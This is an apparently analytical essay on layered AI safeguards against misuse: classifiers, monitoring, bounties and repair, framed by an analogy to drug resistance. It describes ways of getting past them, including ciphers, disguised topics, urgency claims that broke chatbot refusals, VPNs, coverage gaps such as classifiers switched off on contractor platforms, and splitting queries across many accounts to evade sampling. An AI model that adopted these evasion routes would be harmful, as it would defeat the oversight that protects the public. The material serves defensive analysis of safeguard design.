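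Some of the results fit the idea that the accuracy losses from separate tricks add up. Models generally lost more accuracy under jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt (rank correlation 0.69), and the longest jailbreaks often combined several methods. But most of the 28 jailbreaks don't beat current classifiers, so the average loss isn't the loss an attacker would face in getting past a complete set of safeguards. Some elaborate ciphers got past the classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's capability by roughly a third. The institute's automated attack reduced it much less, by about 2% for Opus 4.6.

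The automated attack generated many variants, and the ones that best evaded the classifier didn't degrade the model's answers any more than the others did. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter classifier will force attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model's answers worse.

Resistance that slows a microbe's growth also keeps it rare before treatment, because ordinary microbes outgrow it. A jailbreak has no such competitors, so it can sit in a file for months and work as well as before, unless the developer changes the safeguards or the model.

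Safety depends on how good the jailbroken answers are, which a percentage loss doesn't show. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with the most time to think did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests. If a new model is much more capable than the last, an attacker can lose part of that capability and still get better answers than the old model gives. The study recommends that safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a model is safe enough to release, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making models much worse. The study covers only Claude models and harmless questions, so the losses on dangerous requests could be different.

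The performance loss may still offer some protection against misuse that involves long tasks, because small errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and a jailbreak lowers this to 90%. The chance of completing ten steps without an error falls from 60% to 35%, a relative loss of about 42%. In a preliminary test on a task of this kind, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. A loss that large would hinder someone who wanted the model to carry out a whole project, but it would probably matter less to someone who needed answers to a few questions.

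## Are the safeguards always on, and at full strength?

An attacker has to beat several layers only where several are running. Just as a tuberculosis patient decides whether to take the pills, an AI developer decides where each classifier runs, which subjects it covers and how readily it blocks. Outsiders usually can't see these settings, so most of what is known about gaps comes from the developers.

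Even a small gap can undo most of the protection. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the full set of layers lets through 0.1% of attacks, that refusal training alone lets through 10%, and that the outer layers cover 99% of traffic. If attacks are spread evenly over the traffic, the share that succeed is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 10\% \approx 0.2\%$$

That is twice the rate with full coverage, but still low. However, an attacker who finds the uncovered 1% can send every attempt through it, and 10% of those attempts will succeed.

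### Access routes

One of the largest gaps on record lasted eleven months at Anthropic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes the details from a risk report that the company published in August. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for, and the company concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

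The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. For those eleven months, the contractors faced at most the models' own refusals, which was in effect monotherapy. Monitoring couldn't make up for the missing classifiers because reviewers received no record of the flagged traffic. A test for cross-resistance might well have found the classifiers and the monitoring independent, since they work in very different ways, but one setting disabled both.

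Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent through these platforms, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate exercises in attacking the model. This is fairly reassuring, although checking only the human side of a conversation could miss the disguised requests that also get past input classifiers.

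Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the gap was open. Its summary lists real-time classifiers among the protections on the company's stronger models, though the listed protections were not being applied in full at the time. It rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". By August the company had raised its rating of biological risk to low, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi.

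The commentary also covers a smaller lapse, in which a few contractors used an exploit to get a developer interface key that let them talk to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without restrictions. In this case there were logs, and Anthropic judged the risk to be low after reviewing them. Mowshowitz comments that there is a good chance that anyone who claims to have got past the classifiers went around them and didn't need a jailbreak. He also points out that Anthropic didn't have to disclose much of this. Other developers' silence is therefore poor evidence that their coverage is better.

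A classifier can also be running and still fail to stop a harmful answer. During the 2025 test of Anthropic's prototype, one submission looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this error.

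Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic exempts certain users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand, and IntuitionLabs, a vendor to the life sciences industry, describes an invitation-only verification program for biology researchers. For these users, vetting replaces part of the protection the classifiers provide. The contractor case is a reason to ask who does the vetting and what they could detect.

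In November 2026, Anthropic raised the access route as a possible explanation for Claude's poor results on voting questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections, based partly on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and Claude's were wrong or outdated one time in three. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the researchers had done part of the work through the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it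 had compared Claude's answers on the two routes and found them similar.

Both statements could be true if the missing safeguards do little to prevent factual errors. The case is weak evidence about the weapons classifiers, because Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes measures to make Claude's answers accurate and impartial rather than to block dangerous ones. But the dispute shows that outside researchers may not know which layers they are testing. A study run through the developer interface might make the app look worse than it is. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, since a developer could test the app thoroughly while attackers used the developer interface.

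According to Anthropic's help page, its newest public models, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, run classifiers on every user request. What happens after a request is blocked still depends on how the user reaches the model. IntuitionLabs notes that on the developer interface, a less capable model answers in Fable's place only if the developer has opted in.

### Subjects and models

The most thoroughly tested classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all the questions they gave their testers came from those fields. Good results there don't show that the classifiers would also block requests for help with fraud or harassment.

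Protection can be light on other subjects, such as voting advice. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first, but saying that the user was in a hurry got past most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had supplied lists of candidates. Such a list is far less dangerous than instructions for a nerve agent, so lighter protection makes sense. Still, a claim that a chatbot is "resistant to jailbreaks" applies only to particular subjects, much as a drug is effective only against particular microbes.

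Developers could extend strong classifiers to more subjects. The training method starts from written rules, so a new subject mainly requires new rules and new synthetic examples. But false refusals accumulate. If each subject's classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of traffic, with no overlap between them, then twenty classifiers wrongly block 1%. Results from Sharma and colleagues are consistent with this. Their classifiers for chemical weapons alone raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the same method with rules covering all four kinds of weapon had a false refusal rate of about 1.74%.

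Coverage also varies between models from the same company. In February 2026, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4.6 with real-time classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4, which was also in wide commercial use, had less extensive protections, such as refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry. The reasoning is similar to treating a mild infection with one drug, and it is sound as long as the company's capability tests correctly identify the lower-risk models.

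People misuse less capable models too, so it matters in practice whether safeguards cover older and cheaper ones. The cases in Anthropic's September threat report (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This doesn't show that Fable's safeguards kept attackers away, because Fable wasn't available for much of that period, and Opus 4.6 was still the company's most capable model in February.

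The gap is widest for models whose developers release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer without the classifiers and monitoring. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can retrain the model to refuse less. Even without retraining, a small open model's refusals may fail under repeated attempts, as Bayoumi and colleagues found when their attacker had ten tries at an undefended Qwen.

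The defenses in that study are still useful to a business that hosts an open model for its customers. They need no retraining, and the main added computation is one pass in which the model reads its own answer and produces a single word. But the business has to choose to add them, and they don't stop someone from misusing the same model at home.

A closed model can also lose its outer layers if somebody steals its weights or copies its abilities. One way to copy them is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Mowshowitz, discussing Anthropic's concerns, notes that the copy may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. This is probably one reason Anthropic treats attempts to extract Fable's reasoning more strictly than most other blocked requests, and doesn't let a weaker model answer them.

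### Layers that switch on only when a request looks risky

A developer can also leave gaps by deciding request by request whether to apply a safeguard. The appeal is that most requests are harmless, and extra checks on them cost money and cause false refusals. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their defense this way. A classifier scored each prompt, and the system reworded and marked only those scored as risky, sending the rest to the model with no added defense.

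The classifier cleared 116 (39%) of the 300 harmful requests in the test, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared request was therefore about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. Some of that difference may come from the requests themselves, since plainly worded requests are easier for both the classifier and the model to recognize as harmful. A fairer comparison is with the markers alone, applied to every request.

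| Defense | Attack success on Qwen | Attack success on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Rewording and markers, only on flagged requests | 26.3% | 14.7% |
| Markers on every request | 20.3% | 7.0% |

The selective version lowered attack success only about half as much, even though it used an additional technique. Better techniques could not have rescued it. The success rate behind a gate like this is

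$$P = g\,u + (1-g)\,d$$

where $g$ is the share of harmful requests that the gate clears, $u$ is the success rate without the defense and $d$ is the success rate with it. On Qwen, $g$ was 0.39 and $u$ was 34%. If the cleared requests were typical, even a perfect defense, with $d = 0$, would have left a success rate of 13%. The team's final defense, which applies to every request, let through 9.7% in the same test. The researchers removed the gate and accepted that harmless requests would now bear some of the cost.

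Anthropic's two-stage system also has a gate, because its second classifier receives only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the first stage passes on. The same formula therefore applies, but several design features should make $g$ much smaller.

The first stage is itself a trained defense, a probe that checks every exchange and continues checking as the model writes its answer. If a prompt looks innocent but the answer turns dangerous, the probe can still send the exchange to the second classifier. The gate in the open-model study could not do this because it checked the prompt once and played no further part in the conversation.

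The probe can also have a very low threshold for flagging exchanges, since a false alarm only leads to a further check. The system sends about 110 exchanges for that check for every one it finally blocks (5.5% compared with 0.05%). In the open-model design, a false alarm applied the added instructions to a harmless request, which could cause a false refusal.

In Anthropic's test on past human attacks, a similar probe let through about 1.4% of attacks by itself. It was held to a stricter limit on false refusals than a first stage needs, and refused only 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. But the attacks were fixed, and someone who designed a prompt to keep the probe's score low would probably do better. The probe therefore remains a single point of failure for the outer layers.

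Low cost is what makes it practical to read everything. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe that reads every layer needs

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic's earlier two-stage system used a small language model as its first stage, and that stage accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

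In OpenAI's two-stage systems, as Cunningham and colleagues describe the 2025 versions, a fast classifier first decides whether the content is about biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines it only if it is. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing an attack, so the first classifier should miss few plainly worded requests. A question about toxins disguised as one about cooking could be harder for it to catch, because the disguise changes the apparent topic. Anthropic trained its first stage to look for jailbreak attempts instead. Showing which design misses less would require a direct comparison, with attackers adapting to each.

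### The side effects of a full dose

Just as side effects can tempt a doctor to lower a drug's dose, false refusals and computing costs can tempt a developer to weaken a safeguard. A lower dose can look harmless at first. In the tuberculosis trials, patients improved on a smaller dose of PAS, but more of them developed resistant bacilli than on the larger dose.

Anthropic's first prototype had a 44% refusal rate, far too high for a product. The much milder 2025 version for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Even that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, limited how practical the system was to deploy. The strongest evidence came from thousands of hours of human attacks on the prototype, which was stricter than anything users would receive.

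By January 2026, the side effects were much smaller. The team measured these effects for four designs, including its own version of the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

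If the older pair needed about as much extra computing here as it did in 2025, the new design cut that figure from about 24% to less than 1%. Refusals also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older pair refused only 0.073% in this comparison, so most of that drop apparently came from other changes, such as where the team set the thresholds. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

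Side effects also fall unevenly across users, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false refusals more on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. The probe in the later study flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Even at an overall rate of 0.05%, a toxicologist might trigger the classifier every day, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would hardly notice it. Complaints from users like the toxicologist are likely to be the main pressure to loosen the classifier.

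For small open models, Bayoumi and colleagues compared the protection gained with the false refusals added. They divided the drop in attack success by the rise in false refusals, using the attacker with ten tries. Their figures are for Qwen, and the last column applies the same calculation to their Llama results.

| Defense on every request | Extra false refusals among 250 harmless prompts (Qwen, Llama) | Drop in attack success per point of false refusals, Qwen | The same, Llama |
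|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | 3, 37 | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Markers | 7, 14 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Layered | 25, 44 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that each further point of robustness brings more refusals of harmless prompts than the last. That seems right on Qwen, but the reminder's excellent figure there rests on three extra refusals, and a few more would have changed it completely. On Llama, the three defenses caused about the same number of extra refusals per point. The harmless prompts were also written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. A developer can't choose the right dose from a table like this, because the same reminder caused far more extra refusals per point on Llama than on Qwen.

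The developer's incentives also differ from a patient's. A patient who skips doses bears much of the risk, but a developer who loosens a classifier gets fewer complaints and lower bills, while most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on other people.

One way to ease the pressure is to make false refusals less disruptive. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to a malicious user. A biologist with an innocent question then gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, which makes it easier for the company to keep the classifier strict. The arrangement depends on Opus 5 remaining too weak to be dangerous, and it can frustrate researchers whose work needs the stronger model.

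## How does a human attacker differ from a microbe, and what can monitoring do about it?

A bacillus can't aim its mutations at the drug it faces, and most of them are useless or harmful. Even a mutator strain, which mutates more often, can't aim them. A human attacker has the advantage of being able to plan. Someone who wants to get past a classifier can read the paper that describes it, guess which disguises its training left out, and have an AI model do the tedious part of the search.

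Microbes make up for this by getting many more tries than human attackers do, which favors the developer. HIV enters about $10^8$ new cells a day in one long-infected patient, and each is a new chance to mutate. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack Anthropic's final classifier system, and the testers sent about 198,000 queries in total. One patient's virus gets about 500 times as many tries in a day as those testers had in the whole program. A developer can also limit how many tries an attacker gets, which a doctor can't do to a virus.

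A resistant strain needs contact between people to spread, but thousands of strangers can copy a jailbreak the day someone posts it. Public posting helps attackers, especially unskilled ones, who can reuse what may have taken an expert hours to find. It also gives the developer a chance to read the post.

The harm from one failure also differs. A patient can carry some resistant bacteria and still recover, because the immune system may clear them, but nobody can take back complete instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. This helps an attacker who needs only one answer much more than one whose project needs weeks of help.

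New antibiotics take years to develop, and *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* notes that discovery has declined while resistance has risen. An AI developer, by contrast, can probably retrain a classifier in days and switch it on for all users of a hosted model at once. The developer can also close one attacker's account and leave everyone else's open, whereas doctors can isolate a patient but can't pick out the resistant bacilli. But the developer has to notice the attack before it can do either.

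### How far does a posted jailbreak carry?

A resistant strain stays resistant when it infects a second patient on the same drugs. Jailbreaks seem to transfer less reliably. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, roughly 486 attacks beat a defended Qwen, but only 7% of them worked when replayed once against Llama behind the same defense.

Attacks that had beaten Qwen did hardly better against Llama than fixed prompts did in the team's static test. Those prompts succeeded against the defended Llama 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the defense. Weighting those rates to match the mix of replayed attacks gives an average of about 6.5%.

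The 7% probably understates what a determined copier could do. The models' replies vary from one try to the next, so some of these attacks would have failed on a second try even against Qwen. Someone who found one online could replay it many times. The attacking program also wrote each prompt for a single request and stopped at the first success, whereas people are more likely to share a jailbreak that works on many requests.

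Attacks can carry over much better when somebody designs them to. McKenzie and colleagues succeeded on 33% of the most dangerous requests with an attack they had prepared on a stand-in pipeline. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective prompts carried over well between small models with the same design and safety training. So even if an attack's exact wording carries over poorly, the idea behind it, such as a cipher or code words, may remain useful to anyone willing to adapt it.

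### A layer that works after the answer

Monitoring can cover more than one conversation at a time. Reviewers can read stored conversations without time pressure, compare them with each account's earlier behavior, and look for other accounts that behave the same way.

Besides leading to bans and repairs, monitoring results can change how strict the other layers are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and expanding the context that monitoring covers for them. This is a little like giving a higher dose only to patients whose tests look worrying, which spares everyone else the side effects. However, a new account has no history, so an attacker who opens one may start with the ordinary limits.

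Whether monitoring fails independently of the classifiers depends on what it examines. A later review that uses a similar model to read the same text may miss the same disguises, such as an answer that appears to be about "food flavorings." Account signals, such as the number of requests, the payment method and links to banned accounts, don't depend on the wording.

A signal that is weaker overall can therefore be more useful. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an automated reviewer catches 90% of all attacks but only 20% of those the classifiers miss, because it shares their blind spots. An account signal catches 50% of attackers however they word their requests. Of 1,000 attacks that get past the classifiers, the reviewer would catch 200 and the account signal 500.

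Reviewing the text again later can still help. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that some checks, including human review, are too slow or expensive to run while a user waits. A later check can also use knowledge that nobody had when the conversation took place. Once a developer learns a code, it can search old conversations for it, much as Anthropic went back through its contractors' messages with a newer model.

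Monitoring acts after the other layers, so it adds little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm. It can matter a lot for longer projects. If an attacker needs 200 answers over four weeks and loses access after one week, they leave with about 50. But they still have the jailbreak and can continue from another account unless the developer has fixed the weakness.

Monitoring coverage can fail too. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting disabled both monitoring and the classifiers. Attackers can also falsify account signals such as location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

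### Attacks that leave a trail

Monitoring is most useful against attackers who have to practice on the real system. Suppose a developer reviews 1 in 1,000 queries at random and recognizes an attack half the time. The chance of noticing at least one of an attacker's $N$ queries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^N$$

| Attack | Queries the developer can see | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared on a stand-in, for one request | About 40 | 2% |
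| A persistent person | 1,000 | 39% |
| The AI Security Institute's automated search | About 660,000 | Practically 100% |

To have an even chance of noticing the 40 queries, this developer would need to review about 3.4% of all traffic, or 34 times as much. Real monitoring does better than random sampling because the classifiers' blocks show reviewers where to look. But this also helps mainly against the automated search, which learns by being blocked repeatedly. An attacker who has practiced elsewhere may already have a prompt that is blocked only a few times.

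An attacker could also divide the work. If 1,000 accounts each send 660 of the 660,000 queries, random review would catch about 280 of them. Banning accounts one by one would only slow the search. The developer would have to link the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or near-identical prompts. Better text classifiers wouldn't make these links, and the problem may deserve more attention than it gets in jailbreak research.

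A developer with good monitoring can make it slow and expensive for attackers to practice on its own system, but has little influence over practice on a copy. This strengthens McKenzie and colleagues' case for keeping safeguard models private and unlike public ones, because attackers must then practice on the real system, where the developer can see their queries.

### Paying people to find jailbreaks first

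A bug bounty rewards people for reporting a weakness instead of using it, an incentive that has no counterpart among microbes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest in February 2025 that challenged people to get Claude to answer a weapons-related question at each of eight levels. In eight days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

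Anthropic then moved to testing before release. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offers up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. Testing at this stage can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it for actual misuse.

Bounties work best when honest searchers outnumber malicious ones and look in the same places. Suppose 300 honest and 10 malicious people search equally fast, and the developer repairs each jailbreak as soon as an honest person reports it. The honest group will find any particular jailbreak first about 97% of the time. But if there are 20 separate jailbreaks to find, the chance that a malicious searcher finds at least one of them first is

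$$1 - \left(\frac{300}{310}\right)^{20} \approx 48\%$$

Even if a bounty program finds most of a system's weaknesses before attackers do, an attacker can still have a fair chance of finding one first, especially if the system has many.

Reward rules also determine which jailbreaks people look for. Willison (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic had described the jailbreak that triggered a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company still maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Claude Mythos. A reward reserved for universal jailbreaks would give people little reason to look for narrow ones, even though a narrow one was enough to trigger the government's response.

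### How quickly can a developer repair a weakness?

The best early evidence on repair comes from Peng and colleagues' 2024 experiments. They tested how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, rather than trying to build a defense that nobody could beat.

They used six jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with a classifier checking its inputs. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the input classifier on the imitations and harmless conversations, and set its threshold to keep the rate of false refusals about the same.

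After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. An altered version might use Morse code where the original example used a simple letter-shifting cipher. A vaccine can similarly protect against close relatives of the strain it contains.

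Much of the improvement came from the imitations. With only the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect when the attacks changed.

This was still a fairly easy test, because the researchers had chosen the altered attacks in advance and nobody was revising them against the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the repairs worked might design around them. They also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hard part if the attack relies on a disguise that reviewers don't recognize either.

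Finding a jailbreak may take longer than fixing it. If a developer needs 20 days to notice a jailbreak and 2 days to retrain the classifier, attackers can use it for 22 days. Halving the retraining time saves one day, while halving the time to notice saves ten. Fast repair therefore helps mainly when a developer's monitoring or bounty program finds new jailbreaks early.

Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response may not be enough by itself when one harmful answer could do serious damage. It suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where attackers tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous.

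Developers have since made repair a regular part of their work. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new findings, and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It also retests old jailbreaks, which matters because training a new model can undo a repair. Anthropic recently made a targeted repair, a classifier against the technique that had prompted US export controls. These examples don't show how long repairs usually take, or how well they hold once attackers start adapting to them.

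Fixing some weaknesses requires a redesign, such as Anthropic's switch to an exchange classifier, which probably takes longer than retraining. The institute's automated search can generate new prompts after a repair, so blocking the old ones wouldn't be enough. Limiting how many blocked queries one customer can send may work better, and that again relies more on monitoring than on the classifier.

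### What a ban achieves

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes in detail the company's bans on two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, that used ChatGPT in covert attempts to influence public opinion. The Russian group ran a supposed research center in Latin America through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

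These operations also show why monitoring can catch misuse that a classifier can't. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators asked for help polishing long articles, pitching them to editors and drafting internal reports. Taken one at a time, most such requests look like ordinary office work. The Russians also used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these covered wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the center. It took many conversations from linked accounts to reveal the deception.

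Besides leading to bans, the investigation revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. OpenAI also passed information about both operations to the authorities.

But the bans came too late to prevent all the harm. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale, where most operations it tracks score 1 or 2. Fact-checkers in Ecuador had responded to one of the Russian group's false stories in March, and the Bolivian government had to deny another in May. The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. OpenAI may have closed some accounts well before announcing it, so we can't tell from these dates how quickly it reacted.

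Such an announcement also can't show how much a ban disrupted the operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that, in most cases, OpenAI didn't see the Russians using its models to create campaign material. The center's local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of what it published. The operators could probably have carried on without ChatGPT, with some inconvenience.

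The largest gap is the number of operations OpenAI missed. A company can count only the accounts it catches, so a rise in bans could mean better detection or more misuse. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had announced a ban on another group of Russian accounts, which promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Two such cases so close together might reflect good detection, a large number of operations, or both. They also provide little evidence about jailbreaks for weapons information, where a single conversation might be enough and there may be no long campaign to notice.

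Banned users can come back or go elsewhere. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* has a chapter on "recidivist influence activity" by a group called STORM-2035. The October edition links an operation that Anthropic stopped in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before. A ban can thus protect one company's model while the attacker moves to another, as a patient who changes hospitals takes the infection along. OpenAI could make the link only because Anthropic had published a detailed account of what it found.
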